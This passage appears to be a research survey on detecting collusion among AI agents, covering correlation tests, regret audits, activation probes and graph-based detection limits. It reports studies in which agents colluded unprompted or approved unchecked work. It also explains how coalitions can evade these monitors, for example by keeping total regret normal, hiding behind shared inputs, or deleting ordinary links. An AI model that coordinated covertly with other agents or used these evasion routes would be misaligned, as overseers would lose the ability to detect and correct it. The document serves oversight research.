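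Adding more inputs to the prediction also weakens the test. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that most such tests lose power sharply as the number of conditioning variables grows. In the simplest one, which is based on correlations, each extra variable reduces the effective number of rounds by about one. Conditioning on 500 features of the inputs would leave about 500 of the 1,000 rounds and raise the pair test's threshold from 0.19 to 0.27.

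### Replaying the agents

AI agents have one advantage over human bidders, which is that an auditor may be able to run them again. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) describes an earlier method, the conditional randomization test, which keeps false alarms at any chosen rate if the distribution of X given Z is known. Shah and Peters also note that knowing this distribution makes the problem testable. Replaying an agent on its recorded inputs gives samples from that distribution, provided that the auditor has the same model version and settings. (No published work seems to apply the method to an audit for collusion, so this is an inference.)

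The auditor would replay every agent separately on the inputs it received, combine the results into a new log, and record the highest correlation between any two agents. The auditor would do this 19 times and raise the alarm if the highest correlation in the real log exceeded the highest in every replayed log. If the agents are conditionally independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. Each replay of the running example takes 10 million agent decisions, so the whole test takes 190 million. That is a lot of computation, but it grows only in proportion to the number of agents and rounds.

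A more basic problem is that collusion can pass this test. If one agent's message is part of another's recorded input, the replay reproduces the message's effect, so the test doesn't count it as evidence of collusion. The simulated pricing agents that learned to overcharge would also pass. Each agent set its price separately after seeing its rivals' past prices, so the prices in any round are independent given those inputs. The test is suited to finding dependence through a channel that the inputs don't record.

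### Comparing with unconnected agents

An auditor can also run agents known to be unconnected and use their log as the null model. It is hard to make this comparison fair, and a dispute about the similarity of written answers shows how much the result depends on doing so.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, whereas random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

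Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that most of those random pairs answer different prompts. They looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported as a sign of convergence. Some of the effect remained, because Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that its random pairs are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

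Human controls that could be used instead are becoming hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of crowdsourced answers but didn't use them as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The control agents also need the same incentives as the agents under audit. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and people open questions, such as to name a city. Depending on the condition, participants earned a reward for any valid answer, for matching another participant, or for differing from one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and two people agreed 31% of the time. When rewarded for differing, they agreed 27% and 4% of the time, respectively. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern less strongly.

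Ballestero and colleagues distinguish the similarity that models show without any incentive from the extra similarity they produce when matching is rewarded. An auditor whose null model came from control agents with no reason to match would measure only the first kind, and could mistake the second for secret communication. Running controls with and without the incentive would show how much agreement the agents can reach by reasoning separately about what the others will do. Whoever deployed the agents would still have to decide whether to tolerate that agreement.

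### When innocent agents form groups too

Even a good set of controls will probably have correlated groups in its log, such as agents that share a model or a prompt. The auditor must then determine whether the real log has an additional group. Skeja, Gutiérrez Espinoza and colleagues (2026) study this kind of problem, in which both hypotheses contain hidden structure, in *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing*.

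One of the models is a symmetric table with a row and a column for each of n objects. A share s of the objects is split among ℓ hidden communities of about equal size. Every entry has random noise with variance 1. Entries for two members of the same community are higher by ℓμ on average, where μ measures the strength of the signal. The test has to distinguish between two values of ℓ, such as 1 and 2.

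The total of all entries hardly helps, because it is the same for every ℓ. Each community contains about (sn/ℓ)² entries, so the ℓ communities together add ℓ × (sn/ℓ)² × ℓμ = s²n²μ. More generally, Skeja and colleagues show that patterns without loops have the same averages under both hypotheses. Their test counts patterns with exactly one loop, which resemble the rings of agents behind the eigenvalue test.

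For communities that are small but not too small, they find that low-degree polynomials can separate the hypotheses reliably when μ is above 1/(s√(en)), where e is about 2.718, and fail below that threshold. The same threshold applies to identifying the members of a single community with low-degree methods. It doesn't depend on the two values of ℓ, so distinguishing 1 community from 100 requires the same signal as distinguishing 99 from 100. Doing somewhat better than guessing is easier and has no sharp threshold.

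When the community only has to be distinguished from pure noise, the total does help, as it does for a dense patch hidden in a network. With 10,000 objects, a community of 1,000 and μ = 0.04, the community raises the total by about 2.8 standard deviations, but identifying its members requires μ of about 0.061. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) gives evidence that identifying members can take far longer than detecting the community. If the low-degree heuristic holds for a related testing problem, identifying even part of a community of size n^0.75 with μ = n^(−0.35) takes time of about exp(n^0.7), although the total is enough to detect the community in a large table. Structure in the null model can prevent detection by the total.

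The result doesn't transfer directly to an agent log. The table's entries are independent once the communities are fixed, but the correlations in a log depend on one another. The model also keeps the total signal exactly equal under both hypotheses, while an additional group of agents would normally raise it. To notice that increase, though, the auditor would have to know the total without the group very precisely. The easier test, which only does better than guessing, adds up the table's diagonal, which corresponds to each agent's own variance. Under the shared-signal model, the group doesn't change those variances, so that test wouldn't help the auditor.

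## The case for evidence other than correlated outputs

Even with a perfect null model, an auditor who finds a correlated group doesn't know what caused the correlation. Some researchers therefore propose measuring how much the agents' joint choices harm the people who deployed them, or examining what happens inside the models while they choose. Such evidence could help distinguish a harmful plan from a harmless shared signal, but it requires information that an agent log doesn't contain.

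### Measuring the damage

The auditing framework *Colosseum* needs a task with a written objective, which it expresses as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, and each choice has a finite list of options. The objective is a sum of smaller scores that each depend on a few choices. The agents discuss the task and then choose once. Because the objective is a sum, an auditor can calculate what any other combination of choices would have scored without running the agents again.

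The overall regret is the best score the objective allows (or, in practice, the score in normal operation) minus the score the agents reached. A coalition counts as collusive if its choices cause a regret of at least a chosen threshold Δ. To see who bears the loss, the auditor also calculates each agent's own regret, which is the most the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice minus what it did earn. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret.

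Suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of four software tickets, and agents who pick the same ticket earn nothing. They would earn these points:

| Agent | Ticket W | Ticket X | Ticket Y | Ticket Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The best total is 18, with A on W, B on X and C on Y. Instead, A and B agree that A will take Y and B will take X, and they tell C that W is also taken, so C takes Z. The total is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so the overall regret is 6. Neither A nor B could gain by switching, but C could have earned 4 on W, so C's regret is 3 and the coalition advantage is also 3.

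If C had ignored them and taken W, the total would have been 15. The coalition advantage would then be zero, because C would have done as well as it could once Y was gone. The overall regret would still be 3, so the two measures can differ for the same coalition.

In one experiment, *Colosseum* gave two agents in a team a private channel and compared the team with one that had only a public channel. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models tested, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point for 15. With ordinary prompts, the advantage rose for 11 models, and the rating rose by at least one point for 2.

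*Colosseum* describes the 11 models that showed a rise as colluding unprompted. This is weak evidence, because 11 or more of the 19 models would show a rise about a third of the time even if the channel made no difference. A rise in 15 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

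What agents said often didn't match what they did. Across models, the correlation between the rating and the coalition advantage was slightly negative, at −0.24 with ordinary prompts and −0.14 with collusive ones. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages would overestimate how much these agents colluded and miss others that gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

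Regret can also miss a careful coalition. In a simulated hospital, some coalitions included the agent that allocates shared resources and were instructed to benefit themselves without lowering the total. Overall regret stayed at 0.04–0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for honest teams, although the coalition usually gained an advantage. Only coalitions that sabotaged the task to their own detriment clearly raised regret, to 0.16–0.30.

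The method's main limitation is that it needs a written objective. A hospital simulation has one, but the owners of several thousand purchasing agents probably don't share one. *Colosseum* also assumes that the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition, which is the hardest part of the original problem.

### Auditing one seller at a time

A seller setting prices has a natural objective, its own profit. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test of whether a seller priced in its own interest, given what its rivals charged. The test uses one seller's data and allows sellers' prices to be correlated. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then, and the authors argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid this.

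The test measures calibrated regret. Take all the rounds in which the seller charged a particular price, and find the price that would have earned the most in those rounds. Do this for every price the seller used. The average gain per round from making all these replacements is the calibrated regret:

maximum over σ of (1/m) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)], with u_t(p) = (p − c) · x_t(p).

Here p_t is the price in round t, σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, c is the cost per unit, and x_t(p) is the demand at price p if rivals' prices stay the same. Good learning algorithms bring this regret towards zero whatever rivals do, so any seller can comply on its own.

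The paper gives an example of two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one whose value most exceeds its price, or nothing if neither is worth its price. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers might charge 0.60 and 0.66. At those colluding prices, the first seller earns 0.171 per customer under the paper's demand formula. If its rival stayed at 0.66, it could earn 0.177 by charging 0.52. Its regret, the profit it forgoes by not switching, is therefore small but positive, at about 0.006.

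A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's earnings with those from the best fixed price. Hartline and colleagues show how this measure can fail. Suppose the first seller can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No fixed price would earn more, so the external regret isn't positive. But the seller would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret detects this.

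The simulated pricing agents that would pass a replay test would presumably fail this one, because each could earn more in the short run by undercutting its rivals' recorded prices.

A regulator rarely knows a seller's cost, so the test uses whichever plausible cost makes the regret smallest. In the example, charging 0.60 against a rival's 0.66 is exactly right for a seller whose cost is 0.26. If the regulator considers that cost plausible, a seller whose true cost is 0.10 will also pass. Hartline and colleagues accept this loophole because regulators already have the same difficulty with human sellers.

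The test also needs to know what other prices would have earned, so the seller has to try them occasionally. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a number of rounds that is enough to pass sellers with regret up to r and fail those above 2r. Apart from a constant and a logarithm, it is the square of

(number of price levels × highest price) / (lowest probability of trying any price × r).

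With ten price levels up to 1, each tried at least 1% of the time, detecting a regret of 0.006 requires r = 0.003 and about 10¹¹ rounds. A seller that set a separate price for each of a million customers a day would need about 300 years to complete that many. The bound may be very loose, but the test is better suited to large overcharges than to small ones.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that sellers try every price. Its method calculates the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data, so missing data count against the seller. The paper also shows that a rival can manipulate an algorithm that has low external regret into charging more than the competitive price.

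If the regulator can query the pricing algorithm, it can look for the threats that hold a cartel together. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, freeze the sellers' algorithms and map how they respond to prices as a graph. In simulated markets, two features of the graph were strongly correlated with a standard measure of collusive profit: how many of the shortest routes pass through a single point, and how many points lead directly to the prices where the market settles.

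Auditing sellers separately misses coordination that appears only when their records are compared. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that bidders can reduce a seller's revenue while each bidder's record has exactly the distribution it would have under competition. They argue that a regret audit lenient enough to pass an ordinary noisy market would pass these bidders too.

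In simulations by Xu and colleagues, comparing pairs of bidders reveals the dependence between them, but real markets have strong common causes of correlation. In data from an Ethereum auction, a pair test needed a cut-off of at least 0.50 to keep false alarms at 5%, even after the researchers removed pairs that seemed to share an operator. A longer log didn't lower the cut-off. Tests on outputs alone also can't rule out coordination that agents deliberately conceal.

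### Probes on the models' activations

Rose and colleagues look inside the models instead. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Theirs is a logistic regression that gives each agent a score, higher if its activations look more like a colluder's. They tested it on NARCBench, a benchmark they built with three tiers:

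- **Core** has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four votes on a choice and two members secretly steer the vote. The probes learn from these runs.
- **Transfer** has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock trading and news writing, with 72 runs in total.
- **Stego** has 40 runs of a blackjack game in which, in half the runs, two of the four players pass hidden signals in their table talk.

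The probe scores one agent at a time, so the auditor needs a rule to combine the scores. Rose and colleagues tried five. The simplest takes the highest score in the group. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, this is the generalised likelihood-ratio test for a group of two among four. A third, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are on average, without using the probe.

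Results are given as AUROC, the probability that a random run with collusion scores higher than a random honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All four open-weight models reached 1.00 on Core, and the best rule for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on Stego, but no single rule was best everywhere. By comparison, a Claude Sonnet model that read the blackjack transcripts, with examples from Core, caught only 11 of the 20 runs with collusion.

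A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when false alarms must be rare. On Transfer, with Llama-3.1-70B, the best rule caught 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, and no false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%.

The probes also did poorly when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it, and some agents approved the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Three of the five rules did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The agents stated that they were colluding in only two of those 229 rounds, so it is unclear whether the rest were collusion or just poor judgement.

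### The instruction and the decision

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, even if it couldn't detect whether the agent meant to follow it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Some of the agents received the collusion instruction along with a note that they had decided to refuse, and they did refuse. The table compares the paper's committee results with the claims it questions.

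| Earlier result | Control | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Probes separate colluders from honest agents almost perfectly | Compare colluders with agents who refused the same instruction | AUROC 0.46, no better than chance |
| Near-perfect scores on runs that include the vote | Score every attempt before the vote | The NARCBench probe catches 7% of attempts at 1% false alarms |
| Probes outperform monitors that read the transcript | Build the best possible reader of the agents' public positions | It catches 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argues for the target in public |

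Scoring after the vote makes the task trivial. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, using the refusers as examples of honest behaviour. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote, with a 1% false alarm rate, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and ran the same replies through the model again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, in the code reviews and with two other models. Part of the drop may have occurred because the edited inputs differed from the probe's training data.

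The activations seem to contain some trace of the decision itself. In another set of runs, all the special agents received the same instruction and could choose whether to join. A probe trained on their choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 when the instruction was removed. As an alarm, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and its worst mistakes were flagging honest agents who coordinated in private. Training on all 1,802 agents who joined was no better than training on 214.

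They also fine-tuned a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The stronger probe had an AUROC of 0.995 when separating these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest coordination, but at its old cut-off it flagged 21% of the honest runs. The fine-tuning may have left traces of the colluders' writing as well as their goal, so this result is promising but not decisive.

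A probe that detects a secret instruction is still useful when the auditor can't see every prompt, for example when an intruder has slipped one in, but an auditor who can read them all needs it less. Neither auditor can rely on the probe when collusion develops without an instruction. On published examples of such collusion, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-count classifier scored 0.89 because those agents discussed their plans openly.

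### Searching with individual scores

Probes make a hidden group faster to find, which matters more for large audits than for committees of four. A probe turns each message into one number, so its output is another agent log. In the shared-signal model, no agent's own record shows that it belongs to the group, but a working probe raises each member's own score. For any group size k, the most suspicious group is then the k agents with the highest scores. The auditor can find it by sorting, so the statistical-computational gap for correlated groups doesn't arise. Mohsin and Rahman use this shortcut to scan groups of every size in O(n log n) time.

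The same is true of the coalition advantage in *Colosseum*. The group of k agents with the largest advantage consists of the k agents with the least regret. But some agents will have low regret just because they are good at their jobs, so finding the group quickly doesn't show that it colluded.

A colluder's score still has to stand out among thousands of honest ones. With 10,000 agents and normally distributed scores, keeping the chance of any false alarm to 1% requires a cut-off of about 4.75 standard deviations. In the runs where agents could choose whether to collude, those who joined averaged 4.92 on the stronger probe and those who refused averaged 2.17, so a typical colluder would only just reach the cut-off. Averaging 1,000 independent messages per agent would reduce the necessary shift in a colluder's score to 0.15 standard deviations, but only if all honest agents have the same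 long-run average.

The same probe cut-off probably won't suit agents with different jobs. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe and its cut-off between committee votes and code reviews, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. They could correct this using examples of honest behaviour from the new task, without any labelled examples of collusion. An auditor of 10,000 varied agents would need such honest examples for every kind of work the agents do.

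Individual scores are also weak evidence of whether agents are working together. In an early version of the benchmark, the probe flagged every agent that had the collusion instruction but no partners, so ten agents sabotaging separately could be indistinguishable from ten working together.

All of this requires access to every agent's activations, which rules out closed models that the auditor can use only through an online service. If the agents in a market belong to many firms, each firm would have to run the probe or hand over its data.

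### A graph of hidden states

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for relations between agents' internal states directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Record each agent's hidden state, a list of activations, on many occasions.
2. For every pair of agents, estimate the mutual information between their states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
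3. Treat the results as a graph, with the agents as vertices and the mutual information M(i, j) as the weight of the edge between agents i and j.
4. Calculate L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of each agent's total edge weight. Take the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, and put agents with positive entries on one side and those with negative entries on the other.

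This approximates the split that cuts the least mutual information, with a penalty for very uneven splits. Repeating it on each side can reveal smaller groups.

Twelve simulated agents learned to coordinate in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The first split kept every group intact in four of five repetitions, and further splits identified all six pairs in all five. When two agents swapped groups during training, the graph changed to match their new groups.

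These results are weaker evidence of coordination than they appear. The agents exchanged no messages. Each was a simple network that took as input its identity, a target shared with its group and one shared with its partner. Only the targets changed between episodes, so they were the only possible source of mutual information between the agents' states. The method had found agents whose states were correlated through a common cause, the targets they shared.

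Berg and colleagues ran a control in which agents learned separately to give the same answers as the rest of their group. The graph showed no groups when each agent received its own random input, and clear groups when they all received the same input. But separate networks with independent inputs must have independent hidden states, whatever they have learned, so the graph couldn't have shown groups in the first case. That result therefore doesn't tell us whether groups would appear in a real audit, where agents' inputs overlap.

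The language-model test used the hidden states of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, at four people's names in a prompt, rather than separate agents. In all five repetitions, the split matched the teams described in the prompt, although mutual information was only about 9% higher within teams than between them. When the prompt named one set of teams but described people working across them, the split followed the named teams.

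The method is also still a pairwise test. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²), or about ρ²/2 when ρ is small, so a correlation of 0.1 gives only 0.005. The simulations sorted activations into eight bins over 150 episodes. By the usual approximation, sampling error alone can then give independent variables an estimated mutual information of about 0.16, as much as a true correlation of 0.53 would produce.

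Like the eigenvalue test, the split pools many weakly correlated pairs and runs in polynomial time. If hidden states followed the shared-signal model, the hardness evidence would also apply to the split, and it should miss small, weakly correlated groups. Hidden states would help an auditor only if they were more strongly correlated than the agents' actions, or if their many activations provided much more data per round.

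The simulations estimated mutual information for 64 pairs of activations per pair of agents. Auditing 10,000 agents this way would require about 3.2 billion estimates, which is feasible, but the auditor would again need access to every model's internals. Berg and colleagues recommend using the method to choose groups for closer inspection, and don't consider it a detector of collusion on its own.

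## How far knowing the shape of the group lowers the limit

The evidence that efficient tests miss small, weakly correlated groups comes from a model in which any k of the n agents could form the group. Arias-Castro and colleagues call this the clique model and note that no other choice of possible groups makes detection harder. Applying the statistical-computational gap to audits therefore means assuming that the auditor can't rule out any group of k agents. Auditors usually know something that narrows the possibilities, such as who runs each agent, which agents can contact each other, or how a group would have to organise itself to do its job.

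### Testing a list of groups

In the block model, the agents are in a fixed order and the hidden group is k consecutive agents, such as agents 1 to 10 or agents 2 to 11 when k = 10. With 10,000 agents there are 10,000 such groups (the last few wrap round to the beginning), compared with 3 × 10³³ groups of ten in the clique model. The calculation below would be the same for any other list of 10,000 sets of ten agents.

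The scan test's threshold depends on the number of candidate groups only through its logarithm, which is 9.21 for this list. With 1,000 rounds, the formula gives

ρ = [2√(9.21/1,000) + 2 × 9.21/1,000] / 9 = (0.192 + 0.018) / 9 ≈ 0.023.

For arbitrary groups of ten, the best of the three efficient tests needs a correlation of 0.19, and the full scan needs 0.079. Scanning the list takes about 100 million additions, or about a second on a laptop. The scan now runs in polynomial time, so the gap disappears. Arias-Castro and colleagues also prove that no test can do much better, because detection in the block model is impossible when ρ is far below √(log(n/k)/m)/k.

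The formula's cut-off gives false alarms in at most about 5% of audits. Lowering that limit to 1% raises the threshold to 0.025, while an auditor who knew the right group in advance would need only 0.012. By the formula, lengthening the list to a hundred million groups would raise the threshold only from 0.023 to 0.034, so an auditor can include many unlikely groups with little loss of sensitivity.

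In an audit, such a list could contain the agents that share an operator, a network address or a payment account, those that edited the same page, or those that first appeared in the same hour. (This is an inference, since no published audit seems to have used the block model.)

The auditor must fix the list before seeing the outcomes. An auditor who notices ten agents moving together in the log and then lists them has in effect searched all 3 × 10³³ groups. In a log with no coordination, the most correlated ten agents can appear to have a correlation of about 0.07, three times the list's threshold. The auditor could validly choose groups from the first 500 rounds and test them on the other 500, which raises the threshold to 0.034. But finding the right group in the first 500 rounds is the original search problem again.

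The list also has to be nearly right. If a listed set contains seven of the ten members and three outsiders, only 42 of its 90 ordered pairs are correlated, and the threshold rises to 0.050. If it contains four members and six outsiders, the threshold is 0.18, hardly better than checking pairs.

Common causes are a more serious problem. One operator's agents probably share a model and a prompt, and a correlation of 0.023 would be unremarkable among such agents, so the auditor would have to compare them with other operators' agents.

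Some shapes that sound restrictive still allow a huge number of groups. Suppose 100 firms each run one agent in each of 100 regions, and a cartel assigns every firm a different region. The hidden group then has one agent per firm and one per region, which is the perfect matching model of Arias-Castro and colleagues. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ such groups, compared with 10²⁴² groups of 100 agents without this restriction. The scan's threshold falls only from 0.026 to 0.020, and there are still too many groups to search.

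### Chains in a known network

So far every pair in the group has been correlated. In a relay, each agent may respond only to the one before it, so neighbours on the chain have correlation ψ (psi), agents two steps apart have ψ², and so on. Arias-Castro, Lugosi and Verzelen (2015), in *Detecting a Path of Correlations in a Network*, study such chains when the auditor has one round of data and knows who can contact whom. If the network is a grid in three or more dimensions, the ψ needed for detection is a constant below 1, however large the grid, provided the chain has at least on the order of log n agents.

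The constant doesn't grow with n because a chain can continue in only a few ways at each step. A grid in d dimensions contains at most n(2d)^(k−1) chains of k agents. The paper's test looks for a chain on which more than half of the neighbouring agents posted similar numbers. According to the paper, no polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing the test exactly, though approximations exist.

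With more rounds, a map of the network also helps simple tests. If each of the 10,000 agents in the running example can pass work to six others, the pair test has to check only 30,000 neighbouring pairs instead of 50 million, and its threshold falls from 0.19 to 0.14. The network contains at most 10¹¹ chains of ten agents. Adding up the nine neighbouring covariances along each chain takes about a trillion additions and lowers the threshold to about 0.075. Without the map, the same search would cover about 10⁴⁰ chains and lower the threshold only to 0.14.

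### Which features of a template count

Most theory about other shapes concerns networks. The auditor sees a graph on n agents, in which an edge might mean that two agents exchanged messages. Under the null model, each edge is present independently with probability q. The planted model places a template, such as a chain or a star, on randomly chosen agents and gives its edges a higher probability p.

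Elimelech and Huleihel (2025), in *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, show that when p and q are fixed, the order of the thresholds depends on only three features of the template:

- its number of edges, which has to be well above n for a count of all edges to detect it;
- its largest degree, meaning the most links that any member has, which has to be well above √n for the highest degree in the network to stand out;
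- the number of edges per member in its densest part, which has to exceed a multiple of log n for a scan to find it.

The first two tests are fast. The scan's exact condition is that the number of edges per member times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q (a measure of how much the two probabilities differ) exceeds log n. If every template edge is present and q is 1/2, the densest part must have more than log₂ n edges per member, which is 13.3 for 10,000 agents. The table applies these conditions to four templates, with a cut-off of three standard deviations for the edge count.

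| Template | Number of edges | Largest degree | Edges per member in densest part | Fast tests detect it from | Scan detects it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of k agents | k − 1 | 2 | below 1 | no size | no size |
| Star with k leaves | k | k | below 1 | 430 leaves | no size |
| Clique of k agents | k(k − 1)/2 | k − 1 | (k − 1)/2 | 206 agents | 28 agents |
| k buyers, each linked to all k sellers | k² | k | k/2 | 146 a side | 27 a side |

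(Better fast methods for cliques lower the 206, but only by a constant factor.)

Elimelech and Huleihel prove that if the densest part of a template has far fewer than log k edges per member, as in a chain or a star, either a fast test detects it or no test does. This result helps an auditor little, because a coordinator secretly in touch with 50 agents leaves too little evidence for any test on the network. Even a chain through all 10,000 agents would raise the edge count by only 1.4 standard deviations. Denser templates do have a gap between what any test can detect and what a fast test can, and low-degree polynomials fail in that gap when the number of edges and the square of the largest degree are both well below n.

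*Counting Stars is Constant-Degree Optimal For Detecting Any Planted Subgraph* (Yu, Zadik and Zhang, 2024) proves that, for a template of any shape, the best polynomial test of fixed degree counts stars, provided the background rate of links doesn't shrink as the network grows. A star is an agent together with one or more of its contacts, so a single edge is the smallest star. The count is usually signed, meaning that each possible edge contributes its difference from the background rate. Star counts depend only on how many links each member has, so these tests treat ten separate triangles and one ring of thirty agents alike. Polynomials whose degree grows like log n can use more of the template.

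Star counts also work only if the group has extra links. *Detection of local geometry in random graphs* (Bok, Li and Yu, 2026) studies a group that has none, and mentions colluding firms and coordinated accounts as motivation. Each member has a random list of d features, and two members are linked if their features are similar enough. The required similarity is set so that members link exactly as often as everyone else. Only an excess of triangles reveals the group, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, A is more likely to resemble C.

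The group contains about k³ triangles, and each adds roughly 1/√d to a signed triangle count. Chance fluctuations in the count over the whole network are about n^(3/2), so a global count works when d is below about k⁶/n³. A scan over all groups of size k must allow for fluctuations of about k², so it works when d is below k². For 100 members among 10,000 agents, these limits are 1 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bok and colleagues attribute the gap to the exponentially many possible locations of the group. No gap is known when the group is the whole network. If an auditor had a short list of candidate groups, fluctuations in each would be only about k^(3/2), and the auditor could detect the right group in this example with d up to about a million.

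### Secret pairs and missing links

A group can also hide by keeping the total number of links normal. *The statistical threshold for planted matchings and spanning trees* (Addario-Berry, Angel and colleagues, 2026) considers a network of n agents in which every agent has one secret partner, but the expected number of links is the same as in an innocent network. No test beats guessing if the density of links is well above 1/√n, but a fast test succeeds if it is well below. For 10,000 agents, the threshold is around 100 links per agent.

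The test is easiest to understand when the agents form two equal sides and every link runs between them. In an innocent network, an agent's number of links has mean and variance λ. If each agent has a secret partner, one of its links is certain and the others average λ − 1, so the mean is still λ but the variance is only λ − 1. Estimating the variance from the n agents on one side gives an error of about λ√(2/n), so the test can't detect the difference of 1 once λ is much larger than √n.

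Agents that avoid each other also leave evidence. Huleihel (2022), in *Inferring Hidden Structures in Random Graphs*, considers attackers who have exactly the links in their template and no others among themselves. For instance, a coordinator may talk to every member while the members never talk to each other. If half of all pairs are normally linked, detecting this star is as hard as detecting a clique, because swapping links and missing links turns the members who avoid each other into a clique. An exhaustive search can then detect a star with a few dozen members, whereas all known fast methods need of order √n members. If the members also had ordinary contacts with each other, no test could detect a star that small.

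Identifying the members can be harder than detecting the template. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (Huleihel, 2026) shows that low-degree polynomials fail to recover a template with far fewer than √n edges per member. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 agents each have secret links to 40 others in the group. These 80,000 edges raise the total by about 11 standard deviations, enough to detect the group, but there are only 20 edges per member, well below √n = 100. Even with unlimited computing, the sparsest part of a template determines whether an auditor can recover all of it, so an auditor cannot completely recover a dense core with one loosely attached chain.

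### Wrong templates and deleted links

An auditor who scans for the wrong shape loses much of the advantage. Suppose the auditor looks for a clique, but only half of the group's pairs have a secret link. The other pairs have the usual one-half chance of being linked, so on average three-quarters of all pairs in the group are linked. The scan's condition then requires about 70 edges per member instead of 13.3, and the smallest detectable group grows from 28 agents to about 140.

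The group may also change the background. In *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models* (2025), Elimelech and Huleihel let an adversary delete any edges outside the template before the auditor sees the network. Counting edges then fails, because a clique of 200 adds only about 10,000 edges, and deleting 0.04% of the 25 million background edges cancels them.

Stars are even easier to hide. A coordinator with 430 secret contacts can drop about 215 ordinary ones and have a normal number of links. In simulations, randomly deleting a third of the background edges kept the highest-degree test close to chance at star sizes where, without the deletions, it became more accurate as the network grew.

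No other test can fix this for templates as sparse as chains and stars. If such a template involves a small enough share of the agents, an innocent network usually contains a copy of it by chance. If the adversary deletes everything except that copy, the network looks just like one with a planted template. (Chen and Li's theorem also rules out every test for some tree-like patterns, but in sparse networks with random noise.) This adversary is very powerful, because it can delete any number of other agents' links and can tamper with innocent networks too. A group of real agents could more easily drop its own ordinary contacts than delete other agents' links.

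Dense templates are safer for the auditor. The scan counts only how many of a template's edges are present, so deleting background edges can lower the scores of innocent groups but not the score of the hidden one. Elimelech and Huleihel also give a fast test that still works after the deletions. It gives each pair of agents a weight between 0 and 1 and finds the weights that maximize the total over the observed edges, after correcting for the background rate. To keep the search from giving every edge full weight, the test caps the weight matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues) at that of the template.

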